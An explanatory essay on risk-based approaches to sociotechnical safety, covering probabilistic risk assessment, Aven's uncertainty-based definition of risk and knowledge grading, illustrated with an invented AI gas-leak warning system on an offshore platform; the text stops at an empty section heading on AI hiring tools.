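# Risk-based approaches to sociotechnical safety and their application to AI-enabled systems

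## What do risk, safety and sociotechnical system mean?

Risk-based approaches to sociotechnical safety are ways of judging how dangerous a technology is once people operate it and organisations run it. An analyst asks what could go wrong with the machine or with the workers, managers and rules around it, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The social side of this work began in British coal mines around 1949, and the numerical side matured in the American nuclear industry in the 1970s. The two have always been hard to combine. Many safety researchers hold that accidents in complex systems come from interactions that no calculation of failure probabilities can capture. A group of risk scientists around Terje Aven, of the University of Stavanger in Norway, reply that risk analysis can deal with such accidents if analysts define risk by uncertainty and not by probability alone. The same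 dispute now extends to AI-enabled systems.

### The basic terms

On an offshore oil platform, gas under pressure runs through pipes, and operators in a control room watch for leaks. The company might install an AI that reads the gas detectors and warns the operators when it recognises a leak. The operators would then decide whether to believe the warning and, if they did, close the valves.

*Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines harm as physical or psychological injury or damage. A hazard is a source or condition that can lead to harm. The pressurised gas on the platform is a hazard even when nothing leaks. Risk also concerns whether the harm will occur. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the classic illustration of the ocean as a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while someone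 who crosses it on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one. The paper expresses this informally as risk = hazard / safeguards, so more safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, since a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. The gas-leak AI would therefore count as a safeguard, even though all it provides is awareness.

Engineers often call a safeguard a barrier, meaning a technical or human measure that stops an event from leading to harm or limits the harm. Shut-off valves and fire walls are barriers. The AI's warning is an unusual case because it does not stop gas itself and helps only if an operator hears it, believes it and acts in time.

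The glossary defines safety either as the opposite of risk, so that high safety means low risk, or as the absence of unacceptable risk. The second definition requires someone to decide which risks are acceptable, and Kaplan and Garrick doubted that anyone could do so by looking at the risk alone. A sensible person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no other option offers the same benefits with less risk at a reasonable cost.

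A sociotechnical system is technology, the people who work with it, and the organisations and rules around them, treated as one system. For the platform, that means the pipes and detectors, the operators and their shift pattern, the maintenance contractor, the company and the regulator. An AI-enabled system combines one or more AI components with people, other technology and procedures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly studies AI systems, with their tools, interfaces and surrounding software, rather than stand-alone models. The term "AI-enabled system" also covers the operators and their procedures.

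### From coal faces to disasters

The word "sociotechnical" comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, gives a first-hand account of its origin. Britain's newly nationalised mines were mechanising, but productivity lagged behind and absenteeism averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that men on the Haighmoor seam worked in small groups that managed themselves and swapped roles and shifts. They had few accidents and high output. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanisation had broken the work into one-man jobs under close supervision, because engineers designed whatever organisation the machines seemed to require. Trist proposed treating the people and the equipment as one system, whose performance depends on how well they fit together.

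Trist, Higgin and colleagues later tested this idea in *Alternative Work Organizations* by comparing two coal faces in the same seam with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 14 separate groups each did one task for separate pay, and each had little reason to care what it left for the next. For example, the men who put in roof supports did not worry much about the men who would have to move them. On the other face, 41 men shared one pay packet and rotated through the tasks. The conventional crew lost 6.8% of possible shifts to accidents, compared with 3.2% for the rotating crew. Total absence was 20.0% on the conventional face and 8.2% on the other. Output was 67% of estimated potential on the conventional face and 95% on the other, before any allowance for the conventional face's poorer haulage. The exact sizes of these gaps deserve little weight, because the study compared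 only two faces and their geology differed a little. Still, an analyst who inspected only the cutting machines would have had no reason to expect any gap.

The Tavistock researchers were mostly interested in improving work. *Sociotechnical systems theory and the regulation of safety in high-risk industries* (Le Coze, Pettersen and colleagues, 2017) recounts how their ideas were later linked to catastrophe. From the 1970s, scholars began to treat nuclear power, aviation, shipping and petroleum as one family of high-risk industries. After the Bhopal chemical disaster in India (1984), the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor accident (both 1986), and the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform (1988), explanations that blamed a single broken part or careless worker came to seem inadequate. *Sociotechnical safety assessment within three risk regulation regimes* (Ylönen,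 Engen and colleagues, 2017) calls accidents sociotechnical to mean that they result from connections among technical deficiencies, human errors, poor communication within and between organisations, and weak regulation.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the triplet

Nuclear engineers had meanwhile been trying, with little success, to estimate the probability of a disaster. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a 1953 proposal from General Electric's plutonium works at Hanford to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, study each link and combine the results. The company could not make this work, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure. In the 1960s a contractor's estimates of the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident were as low as one in 10,000 trillion per year. At that rate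 a reactor would run for some 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident, and the government's own experts did not believe it.

Better methods arrived from the aerospace industry, and in 1972 the government recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, 70 person-years of work and about four million dollars. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial reactors of that type had then run for only some 200 reactor-years, with no core melts, so the team had to calculate the figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), breaks accidents into events, gives each event a probability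 and combines those probabilities.

Kaplan and Garrick supplied the definition of risk that goes with the method. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They objected to the common formula for risk, "probability times consequence". A fire that kills one person every ten years and an explosion that kills a hundred people every thousand years both average 0.1 deaths a year, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk. They proposed instead a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage.

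### An event tree and a fault tree

Analysts can use an event tree to generate the triplets. They start with an initiating event and consider, in order, whether each barrier works. In the gas leak example, with numbers invented for illustration, leaks occur 0.2 times a year. The AI fails to warn operators of 5% of leaks. When warned, operators fail to close the valves in time in 10% of cases. If the gas keeps flowing, it ignites in 10% of cases.

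| AI warns? | Operators close valves? | Gas ignites? | Calculation | Times per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | – | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.1710 | Small release |
| Yes | No | No | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0171 | Large release |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0019 | Fire |
| No | – | No | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.0090 | Large release |
| No | – | Yes | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.0010 | Fire |

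Three yes-or-no questions would give eight sequences, but the tree has only five because it assumes that operators without a warning have no other way to notice the leak, and that gas does not ignite once the valves are shut. Rasmussen's team pruned their trees in the same way. For example, if a reactor loses all electric power, there is no need to ask whether the electric pumps start.

The two fire rows add up to 0.0029 fires a year, or one in about 345 years. About two thirds of that comes from cases in which the AI worked but the operators did not act. Halving the AI's miss rate would therefore cut the fire frequency by about 16%, while halving the operators' failure rate would cut it by about a third.

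If there are too few leaks on record to estimate the 5% chance of no warning by counting missed warnings, the analyst can build a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes through logic gates. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the probabilities roughly add. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and the probabilities multiply. For example, there might be no warning because the AI does not recognise the leak (0.04) OR because no detector data reach it. No data reach it only if detector network A fails (0.1) AND detector network B fails (0.1), which has a probability of 0.01. Adding this to 0.04 gives 0.05, or 5%.

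The multiplication is valid only if the two networks fail independently. If one technician has miscalibrated both, the chance of losing the data is closer to 0.1 than to 0.01, and the total rises towards 0.14. Engineers call failures that share a cause common mode failures. Rasmussen's team spent much of its effort looking for them, because ignoring them can make the calculated risk of a dangerous system much too low.

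### Two kinds of uncertainty

The 5% also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation between similar cases, such as the size of the leak and whether the wind carries the gas towards the detectors, and more knowledge doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more knowledge can reduce it. For example, the AI may not have been tested on enough real leaks to tell whether it misses 5% of them or 20%. If it misses 20%, fires on the platform are nearly twice as frequent as at 5%, at 0.0056 a year. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the two kinds with a coin. Tossing it 10,000 times shows the share of heads, but the result of the next toss remains uncertain. They used "frequency" for the share and "probability" for a person's state of knowledge, and they wanted analysts to draw a curve of probability over the possible frequencies instead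 of giving a single figure. Most of the component failure rates in the Reactor Safety Study were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. A review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the methods in 1978 but found that Rasmussen's team had still understated the uncertainty. In January 1979, as Bartel relates, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

### What a list of scenarios may miss

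All of this depends on how complete the list is. Rasmussen's team conceded that they could not prove it contained every important accident, though they thought a serious omission unlikely. Critics worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick gave two answers. The first was that any alternative to a reactor also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too. This is true, but the gaps need not be equally large, because a technology with a long record leaves less room for surprise than a new one. The second was to add a category called "other" to the list and estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

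That fact is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who starts by treating all frequencies of an event as equally plausible, and then learns that it didn't happen in 200 reactor-years, can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once in 67 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate for a core melt was far lower, at one in 20,000 reactor-years. We also can't infer from a clean record how much damage an unimagined accident would do.

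Two months after the Commission withdrew its endorsement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open while the control panel indicated that it was closed. Bartel notes that Rasmussen's model for a pressurised-water reactor had no sequence in which operators turn off pumps they need because they have misread a meter. But the accident counts only partly against the method. The model described a plant with a different design, and the study had already identified small coolant leaks, like this one, as a more important danger than people had supposed. The study also included human error, and in several systems errors in operation, testing or maintenance outweighed hardware faults. But it did not include operators misreading their instruments in this way.

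A deeper objection is that a longer list of possible failures would not be enough. People adapt, organisations drift away from their written procedures, and parts that work well separately can interact badly. Aven and colleagues call a system complex when nobody can accurately predict its behaviour from the functions and states of its individual components, which are what fault trees are built from. AI makes this problem worse. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can broadly specify in advance how a system fails, but Jackson and colleagues point out that large language models can fail in ways that mask their own errors. Some critics abandon the list altogether, as the engineer Nancy Leveson does in STAMP, which models accidents as failures of control.

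The gas-leak tree illustrates the problem. Suppose the company makes the AI more sensitive, and its miss rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. If nothing else changes, fires become rarer. But a more sensitive AI may also give more false alarms, and after some months of them the operators take longer to respond. If they now fail to act on 20% of real warnings instead of 10%, the fire frequency rises from 0.0029 to 0.0044 a year, an increase of about half, even though no component has broken. An analyst who updated only the AI's miss rate would have reported a decrease in fire frequency.

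## What does a risk-based approach to sociotechnical safety claim?

Aven and Ylönen (2018), in *A risk interpretation of sociotechnical safety perspectives*, agree with critics of risk analysis that nobody can fully predict complex systems. But they think the criticism applies to an older idea of risk. Most earlier attempts to relate sociotechnical safety to risk relied on probabilistic risk assessment. They argue that the risk field can support the sociotechnical view and add to its methods if analysts make uncertainty a main component of risk.

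### Three features of the sociotechnical view

Aven and Ylönen start from three features of the sociotechnical literature. First, safety management needs a holistic view that draws on the social sciences as well as engineering. Second, nobody can fully predict or control a complex system. Third, managers therefore need to build robustness and resilience as well as analyse risk. Resilience is a system's ability to keep or regain its functions after a disturbance, including an unforeseen one. Robustness is the related ability to reach set goals despite large gaps in knowledge.

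Ylönen and colleagues had argued for the first two features a year earlier. They wanted safety assessments to combine engineering, human and organisational factors, management systems, and relations with regulators and the public. On the platform, such an assessment would cover how often detectors fail, how the control-room screen presents a warning, and how the company learns from near misses. They also argued that prediction fails because engineers have incomplete knowledge of very complex or new systems, models of human thinking do not predict how people adapt, and managers decide on ambiguous information. Companies have often said before an accident that they followed their procedures, but it emerged afterwards that the procedures were too simple to follow in practice.

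Probability-based risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, is poorly suited to all of this. Much of what a sociologist knows about a control room does not take the form of a failure rate. An accident that nobody has listed adds nothing to the calculated risk, however likely it is, so a measure against unlisted accidents looks worthless. For example, if the company trained its operators to spot leaks with the AI switched off, no figure in the platform's event tree would change, because the tree includes no way for operators to notice a leak without a warning.

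### Risk as consequences and uncertainty

Aven (2010), in *On how to define, understand and describe risk*, proposed replacing probability with uncertainty in the definition of risk, because analysts who go straight to probabilities can easily overlook important uncertainties. Under this definition, risk is the consequences of an activity and the uncertainty about them, written (C, U). Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, gives the example of an offshore installation. Gas leaks and blowouts may occur and hurt people, but nobody knows which will occur or what the effects will be. The people on board therefore face a risk even before anyone calculates it.

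To describe that risk, an analyst must choose consequences to study, a measure of uncertainty and a body of knowledge to rely on. Aven writes this description as (C′, Q, K).

| Symbol | Meaning | On the platform |
|---|---|---|
| C | The actual consequences of the activity | Whatever leaks, fires, injuries and lost production follow, including kinds nobody has imagined |
| U | Uncertainty about C | Nobody knows in advance what will happen |
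| C′ | The consequences the analyst specifies | A fire |
| Q | A measure of uncertainty about C′ | A 0.29% chance of a fire in a given year |
| K | The knowledge behind C′ and Q | Leak records, tests of the AI, and the assumption that operators fail to act on 10% of warnings |

Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the set of scenarios, probabilities and damages. Aven treats that set as one possible description of the risk, and Aven and colleagues insist that no such description is the risk itself. In Aven's view, the analyst's job doesn't end with calculating a figure, because the figure only describes the risk. The analyst still has to ask what C might contain that C′ leaves out, such as an injury to an operator sent to check a false alarm, and which parts of K could be wrong. The 10% is an obvious candidate, since operators may respond less often once the AI has misled them a few times.

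Aven also uses the distinction to partly answer social scientists who call risk a social construction. Interviewed by Ylönen for a University of Stavanger podcast, Aven agrees that risk assessments are socially constructed, because analysts make judgements in a social setting. The sociologist Ulrich Beck held that risk and the perception of risk are the same thing, but that does not follow from risk assessments being socially constructed.

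Probabilities are part of the risk description. In Aven's preferred interpretation, a 5% chance that the AI misses a leak means that the analyst is as unsure about a miss as about drawing one particular ball from an urn of 20. This probability is a degree of belief given K, so it has no true value to match. It differs from the share of leaks that the AI would miss in the long run, which Kaplan and Garrick would call a frequency.

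### Why a low probability does not make something safe

If "safe" means without unacceptable risk, and risk includes uncertainty, then a low probability of harm is not enough to show that something is safe. In the podcast, Aven gives the example of commercial flying, which has about 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights. Aven calls it safe both because this figure is low and because extensive, relevant data support it.

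Suppose two suppliers each offer the platform an AI with an observed miss rate of 5%. One AI missed 50 of 1,000 real leaks on similar platforms, and the other missed one of 20 simulated leaks. The event tree gives 0.0029 fires a year for both. But the 95% confidence interval for the long-run miss rate is roughly 4% to 7% for the first AI and about 0.1% to 25% for the second, even if the simulations were perfectly realistic. A 25% miss rate would mean 0.0065 fires a year, more than twice as many. The company could reasonably accept the first AI and reject the second. Aven therefore wants analysts to report the strength of the knowledge behind a probability along with the probability.

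This is a problem for regulations that set numerical limits. Aven and Ylönen (2016), in *Safety regulations*, note that industrial safety rules mostly state what companies must achieve and rely on probability-based acceptance criteria, and they suggest ways to revise how such criteria are used. A hypothetical limit of one fire in 300 years shows why that might be worthwhile. The platform passes, at one in 345 years, but if the AI in fact misses 20% of leaks, the figure is about one in 180 and the platform fails. A company that reported only the first figure would meet the limit because of an assumption that the regulator might never see.

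More testing would help, but judging a product safe would still depend partly on values. Even after extensive testing, engineers may be unable to rule out a rare failure 25 years later. Aven points out that deciding to disregard that possibility involves values, even though only experts understand the evidence well enough to make the decision.

### Three strategies for managing risk

Aven sets out three strategies for managing risk. A risk-informed strategy uses risk assessments to decide which risks to avoid, reduce, transfer or keep. A cautionary or precautionary strategy prepares for uncertainty and surprise with measures such as containment, redundancy, safety factors, flexible responses and attention to early signs of trouble. A discursive strategy uses discussion to clarify facts, involve the people affected and make someone accountable. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) recommends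 a mixture in most cases. More caution is needed when stakes are higher and uncertainties larger, and more discussion is needed when people disagree about what the evidence means or which values matter.

For the gas-warning AI, a company using the risk-informed strategy would start from the event tree. Most of the calculated fires follow warnings that operators failed to act on, so the company should probably spend money on the control room first.

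Under the cautionary strategy, the company might keep the old fixed-threshold gas alarm running alongside the AI. If the old alarm caught 70% of the leaks that the AI missed, and operators responded to it equally well, fires would fall by about a fifth, from 0.0029 to 0.0023 a year. The company might want the old alarm even if it doubted the 70% figure, because the alarm could also help if the AI failed in a way nobody had foreseen, provided the two did not share the same faulty detectors. The company could also log every warning that operators ignored, since a rising number would be an early sign of the false-alarm problem.

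The discursive strategy would matter most when people disagreed about the warnings. The supplier may see 40 warnings without a confirmed leak as early detection of small leaks, while operators see them as false alarms. Even if they agreed on the facts, they might disagree about how much lost production from unnecessary shutdowns is acceptable. Operators' distrust might also be informative. Aven argues that lay judgements of risk sometimes capture uncertainties that experts omit when they rely only on probabilities and past data.

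The cautionary and precautionary principles differ. In *The Importance of Resilience-Based Strategies in Risk Analysis, and Vice Versa*, Aven and Thekdi (2018) say the cautionary principle means taking protective measures or not carrying out an activity whenever its consequences are serious and uncertain. They reserve the precautionary principle for scientific uncertainty about the consequences. Aven (2023), in *A risk and safety science perspective on the precautionary principle*, adds that this uncertainty must be considerable, and attributes much of the confusion about the principle to people applying it to any decision that gives weight to uncertainty. The cautionary principle clearly applies to the platform. It is less clear whether the precautionary principle does, because engineers understand gas fires well but may not understand why the AI misses certain leaks.

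### A solution or a new label?

The wider definition can include all three sociotechnical features, but dealing with them is harder than including them in a definition. In the podcast, Aven concedes that surprises cannot be quantified and that "we cannot fully describe and assess this type of risk". This is very close to the position of the critics, who had also already recommended the remedy, resilience.

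Part of the argument about resilience is true by definition. Aven and Thekdi split risk into the uncertain occurrence of events and the uncertain consequences once an event has occurred. They equate the second part with resilience and conclude that resilience is part of risk. A resilience researcher could reply that resilience is an ability of the crew and the equipment, whereas uncertain consequences are what people face when that ability may fall short. Calling both "risk" does not show how to build the ability.

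Aven and Thekdi have a better argument, which does not depend on the label. They accept that a company can improve resilience without knowing what will go wrong, for example by adding a spare component. But money is limited. If a system copes with a likely event but not with an extremely unlikely one, spending on the unlikely one may greatly improve resilience but barely reduce risk. Anyone choosing where to spend therefore needs at least a rough judgement of what is likely. Studying particular threats can also lead to better defences. Medicine, for example, investigates why infections occur as well as strengthening the body in general. These are good reasons to keep risk analysis alongside resilience, even under the older definition.

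Aven and Thekdi also claim that a system can count as resilient even if it cannot withstand some improbable event. By Aven's standard, this should hold only if strong knowledge supports the judgement that the event is improbable.

The new definition might have helped catch the false-alarm problem, because it requires analysts to write down that the 10% assumes a stable response to warnings, and a reader might then question that assumption. But a careful analyst could have done the same with Kaplan and Garrick's method, which already allowed for uncertainty about frequencies. Under either approach, analysts would still need to learn how operators react to false alarms from people who study control rooms. The new definition is therefore a modest improvement that gives analysts less excuse to report a number without its assumptions.

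Others would rather repair the equation. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on AI systems that assist human operators in safety-critical work, finds that standard expressions of risk leave out sociotechnical interaction. It proposes adding a variable called sociotechnical alignment, which estimates how harmoniously the parts of the system work together. This would at least force an analyst to consider whether the operators trust the AI. But someone has to justify the estimate, and the analyst could easily count the same problem twice, because the operators' 10% failure rate on the platform already reflects part of it. On Aven's view, the new variable would be another part of the description and would depend on background knowledge as much as the rest does.

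### Who should define risk?

Many practitioners have not adopted the new definition or see little value in it. Norway's petroleum regulator adopted a version in 2015, and *Risk in transit* (Haavik et al., 2023) reports interviews with oil company employees and consultants about the effects. One risk manager, whom Ylönen quotes in the podcast, called it "just another way of describing the same". The manager already worried about leaks, people caught in equipment and damaged tools, and was happy to define risk as probability times consequence.

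The pragmatic view, as Aven calls it, would leave such a manager alone. The strongest version of this view is that insurers, doctors and engineers use the word "risk" for different purposes, that they understand those purposes better than a theorist does, and that a definition is good if it helps them. The view has a precedent in the Society for Risk Analysis's first attempt to define risk, which Stan Kaplan recalled in a 1996 speech quoted in *The Words of Risk Analysis*. After four years of work, a committee gave up and recommended, "Let each author define it in his own way", asking only that authors explain their definitions clearly.

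In a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, Aven argues that practitioners need general guidance on what risk means, and calls the pragmatic view anti-scientific. Aven's main objection is that this view leaves practitioners' mistakes uncorrected. Someone who equates risk with probability times consequence has missed a distinction that risk scientists established long ago, and may neglect everything the product leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick had earlier objected that the product can be the same for frequent small accidents and rare disasters. It also doesn't show how much an estimate depends on assumptions, such as the 10% for the platform's operators.

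A reviewer of one of Aven's papers objected that the manager was not necessarily wrong. Aven answers that the manager may well handle risk usefully in practice but has still misunderstood the concept. Both could be right, because a manager who watches for leaks and trapped workers is attending to uncertain consequences, whatever the definition on paper. The misunderstanding matters once the manager has to rank hazards or explain the ranking to someone else. "Anti-scientific" seems too strong for people who want definitions to suit their work. Aven also accepts tailoring, and thinks risk science should specify when a measure such as expected loss is appropriate. The charge fits only those who deny that general knowledge about risk could correct a practitioner.

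The Norwegian interviews partly support both sides. Haavik and colleagues found that the new definition had raised awareness of uncertainty and changed some risk analysis tools. The rules also let companies treat uncertainty in ways that suited them, as a pragmatist would want. But companies came to understand uncertainty differently, which made it harder for the regulator to audit them in a structured way. Aven can take this as evidence that practitioners need more guidance, while a pragmatist can point out that the companies understood uncertainty differently even though they shared a definition.

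## How is uncertainty described when a probability is not enough?

Even with a shared definition of risk, an analyst still has to decide how to describe uncertainty. Aven describes risk as (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the specified consequences, Q is a measure of uncertainty and K is the knowledge behind both. Most of the difficulty is in K, because an analyst can correctly calculate a probability from a false assumption.

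### A bet on a die

Aven, in *Risk Management*, a set of slides on the Norwegian oil industry's website, uses a simple game to make this point. John offers a player one throw of a die. The player wins 6 if it lands on any number from 1 to 5, and loses 24 if it lands on 6. With a fair die, the expected gain is

(5/6 × 6) − (1/6 × 24) = 5 − 4 = +1

This looks like a good bet. But the calculation assumes that the die is fair, and John may have brought the die. If it is loaded and lands on 6 with probability 0.3, the expected gain is

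(0.7 × 6) − (0.3 × 24) = 4.2 − 7.2 = −3

The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the danger to the player comes from assuming that the die is fair. If p is the probability of a 6, the expected gain is 6 − 30p. This becomes negative once p exceeds 0.2, which is not far above the 0.167 for a fair die.

Testing the die would take many throws. A fair die gives five sixes in 30 throws on average, but after that result the 95% confidence interval for p would still be about 6% to 35%, which includes the loaded die. Even if exactly one throw in six landed on 6, the player would need about 500 throws to rule out a p of 0.2.

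In this game, C′ is the win or loss, Q is the pair of probabilities, and K includes the belief that the die is fair. As with the two suppliers' AIs, the same C′ and Q can be based on very different knowledge. A player who has just met John should ask to see the die, but would know this only from K.

### What the probability refers to

Flage and Aven's *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (2009) writes the probability of an event A given knowledge K as P(A|K). This is a subjective probability, meaning the analyst's degree of belief. They concluded that such a probability is not itself uncertain. For example, a player who assigns a probability of 1/6 by assuming that a die is fair may doubt whether the die is fair, but has no doubt about the probability given that assumption.

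Offshore analysts more often treated a probability as an estimate of a true long-run frequency, then warned that the estimate was uncertain. Flage and Aven thought this made results hard to communicate and weakened the conclusions when uncertainties were large. This approach also requires imagining many repeats of the same situation, which is easy for throws of a die but much harder for the first year of a new AI on one particular platform.

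For the die, the disagreement is partly about words. A player who thinks there is a 10% chance that the die is loaded can include this in the probability of a 6:

(0.9 × 1/6) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.18

The expected gain is then +0.6, and Kaplan and Garrick's curve of probability over possible frequencies would give the same answer. Someone might conclude that a careful enough probability makes K unnecessary.

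But the 0.18 depends on the new assumptions that the die is either fair or loaded to exactly 0.3, that the 10% is reasonable, and that John does not swap dice between throws. Averaging also loses information. A player who reached 0.18 by averaging could learn a lot from inspecting the die, but a player who reached the same number by watching 10,000 throws could not.

An analyst can say that a result holds given K, but the decision-maker who acts on it suffers any loss whether or not K was right. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, therefore recommend that decision-makers treat K as containing possible sources of risk.

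### Intervals instead of single figures

An analyst who is unwilling to name a single probability can give an interval. For John's die, the player might say that the probability of a 6 is between 1/6 and 0.3. This means that the player is not willing to be more precise, not that the interval is a range around some true probability.

However, an interval may not help anyone decide. The player's expected gain now lies anywhere between −3 and +1, so it is still unclear whether to bet. Aven and colleagues suggest using both an interval and a single figure, because the interval is normally based on stronger knowledge but is less informative. Intervals also depend on assumptions. This one is wrong if John has loaded the die to give a probability above 0.3.

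More elaborate alternatives include fuzzy logic, which lets a statement such as "the leak is large" be partly true, and evidence theory, which lets an analyst leave some belief uncommitted. Kutej and Rass (2026) collected about 370 candidate publications for their review of such methods, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*. They found that probabilistic methods still dominate and that everyday risk management in many fields makes limited use of the others. Aven has mostly kept probabilities, sometimes as intervals, and added a judgement of the knowledge behind them.

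### Grading the knowledge

Flage and Aven proposed criteria for that judgement. They graded uncertainty as minor, moderate or significant, and later publications turned these grades into strong, moderate and weak knowledge.

| Aspect of K | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and models | Analysts understand the phenomena well, and their models are accurate enough | Analysts do not understand the phenomena well, or have no model or a poor one |
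| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broad agreement | No agreement |

Knowledge is strong only if it meets all four conditions in the middle column, and weak if it meets any in the right-hand column. Moderate knowledge falls in between, for example when analysts understand a phenomenon well but use a crude model of it. Aven later added that someone must have examined the knowledge thoroughly, which is useful since experts may agree only because none of them has checked.

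Flage and Aven give the example of a compressor module on an offshore installation. The analyst needs the probability that leaking gas ignites, but has only a very simple model of how the gas spreads and little confidence in it. The analyst can still assign a probability, but should report with it that the spread of the gas is an uncertainty factor, meaning something in the background knowledge that could turn out differently. The number of people nearby is another uncertainty factor. Analysts commonly use an average based on how much time the crew spends in the area, but the number present varies greatly, so an explosion could kill nobody or many people.

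Weak knowledge about an input matters more when the conclusion depends heavily on that input. Flage and Aven call sensitivity significant if relatively small changes in an input would alter the conclusion, and minor if only unrealistically large changes would. In John's game, the player has weak knowledge of p, and sensitivity is significant because the bet is no longer favourable if p rises from 0.167 to 0.2. If a 6 cost the player only 1 instead of 24, the bet would stay favourable until p reached about 0.86, so the player would have little reason to worry about knowing so little about the die.

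Flage and Aven also argue that a measure can reduce risk by reducing uncertainty, even if the calculated figure hardly changes. On the gas platform, the company might test its AI on another 1,000 real leaks and confirm the 5% miss rate. By this reasoning, the tests would have reduced the risk even though fires would be as frequent as before. That sounds odd to anyone who thinks of risk as a property of the platform. The tests would still be worth paying for, because they could have revealed a miss rate of 20% before the company relied on the AI.

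### When an assumption fails

A single grade for all of K does not show which assumption to worry about. Aven's concept of assumption-deviation risk assesses each assumption separately. The analyst lists the assumptions and asks how reality might deviate from each, how likely the deviation is, how it would affect the result, and how strong the knowledge behind these answers is. The company then tries to reduce the risk from the worst deviations.

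The gas platform, at 0.0029 fires a year, only just meets the hypothetical limit of one fire in 300 years. The table shows how three deviations, again with invented numbers, would change the platform's fire rate. The last column gives the value at which the platform would reach the limit, calculated by working backwards as Flage and Aven suggest.

| Assumption | Possible deviation | Fires per year if it happens | Value at which the platform reaches the limit |
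|---|---|---|---|
| Operators fail to act on 10% of warnings | 20%, after months of false alarms | 0.0048 | About 12% |
| The AI gives no warning of 5% of leaks | 14%, because one mistake disables both detector networks | 0.0045 | About 7% |
| There are 0.2 leaks a year | 0.4, according to a second set of records | 0.0058 | 0.23 |

Each of these deviations, and even much smaller ones, would break the limit. The number of leaks has the largest effect but is not necessarily the most urgent problem. If the company has decades of records from similar platforms and good reason to distrust the second set, it can treat the deviation in leaks as unlikely. If nobody has measured how operators respond to an AI that often gives false alarms, the 10% deserves attention first.

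Deviations can also occur together. Analysts should consider such combinations, according to the Norwegian industry's checklist, which Aven's slides reproduce. If the operators and the detectors both deviate as in the table, the expected number of fires on the platform is 0.0062 a year, more than twice the original figure.

The method works only for assumptions that someone has noticed. Flage and Askeland (2020), in *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments*, distinguish explicit assumptions, such as the number of people exposed to a hazard, from tacit ones that analysts may make while judging a probability. An analyst who uses the 5% miss rate from last year's tests may tacitly assume that the supplier has not updated the AI since. There may also be far too many assumptions to examine each closely. Khorsandi and Aven (2017), in *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative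 risk assessments*, acknowledged that the concept was still hard to apply and proposed a semi-quantitative version.

### Three kinds of surprise

Some events are missing from C′, and others are listed but have such a low probability that everyone ignores them. In a chapter of *The Illusion of Risk Control*, edited by Motet and Bieder (2017), Aven uses the popular term "black swan" for an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge, and distinguishes three types.

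Unknown unknowns are events that the whole scientific community is unaware of, such as the emergence of a new type of virus. Unknown knowns are events that the analysts missed but other people knew about. The third type is events that the analysts considered but judged too unlikely to matter. Aven places the tsunami that damaged the Fukushima nuclear plant in this third group because analysts had judged its probability negligible and removed it from the relevant lists.

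The same event can surprise one person and not another. Aven imagines a man who drinks from a container that normally holds water but this time holds something toxic. He is surprised, though a risk analyst might have listed the possibility. In a real risk assessment of a critical maintenance operation, the results depended on a key assumption that nobody on the team had questioned. This was a potential unknown known, because people elsewhere had already questioned the assumption but the team had not heard their criticism.

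The three types call for different remedies. To reveal unknown knowns, Aven suggests red teaming, in which a separate group challenges the assumptions and looks for other interpretations. Another technique is to ask how someone could cause a particular failure on purpose. If a red team on the gas platform tried to make the AI miss a leak, it might discover that the developers had trained the AI only on leaks in calm weather. For events judged too unlikely to matter, Aven recommends that experts from outside the core team review the low-risk list for evidence that each event could happen, including past cases and dissenting opinions.

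None of this will reliably find an unknown unknown. An analyst cannot tell beforehand whether a gap in the list is an unknown unknown or an unknown known, so the categories are more useful for planning a search than for estimating how much it missed. The search also has no obvious stopping point, because someone can argue for considering almost any event. In the University of Stavanger podcast, Aven warns that people who focus too much on surprises could become so risk-averse that "nothing good would happen".

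### A test on AI hiring tools

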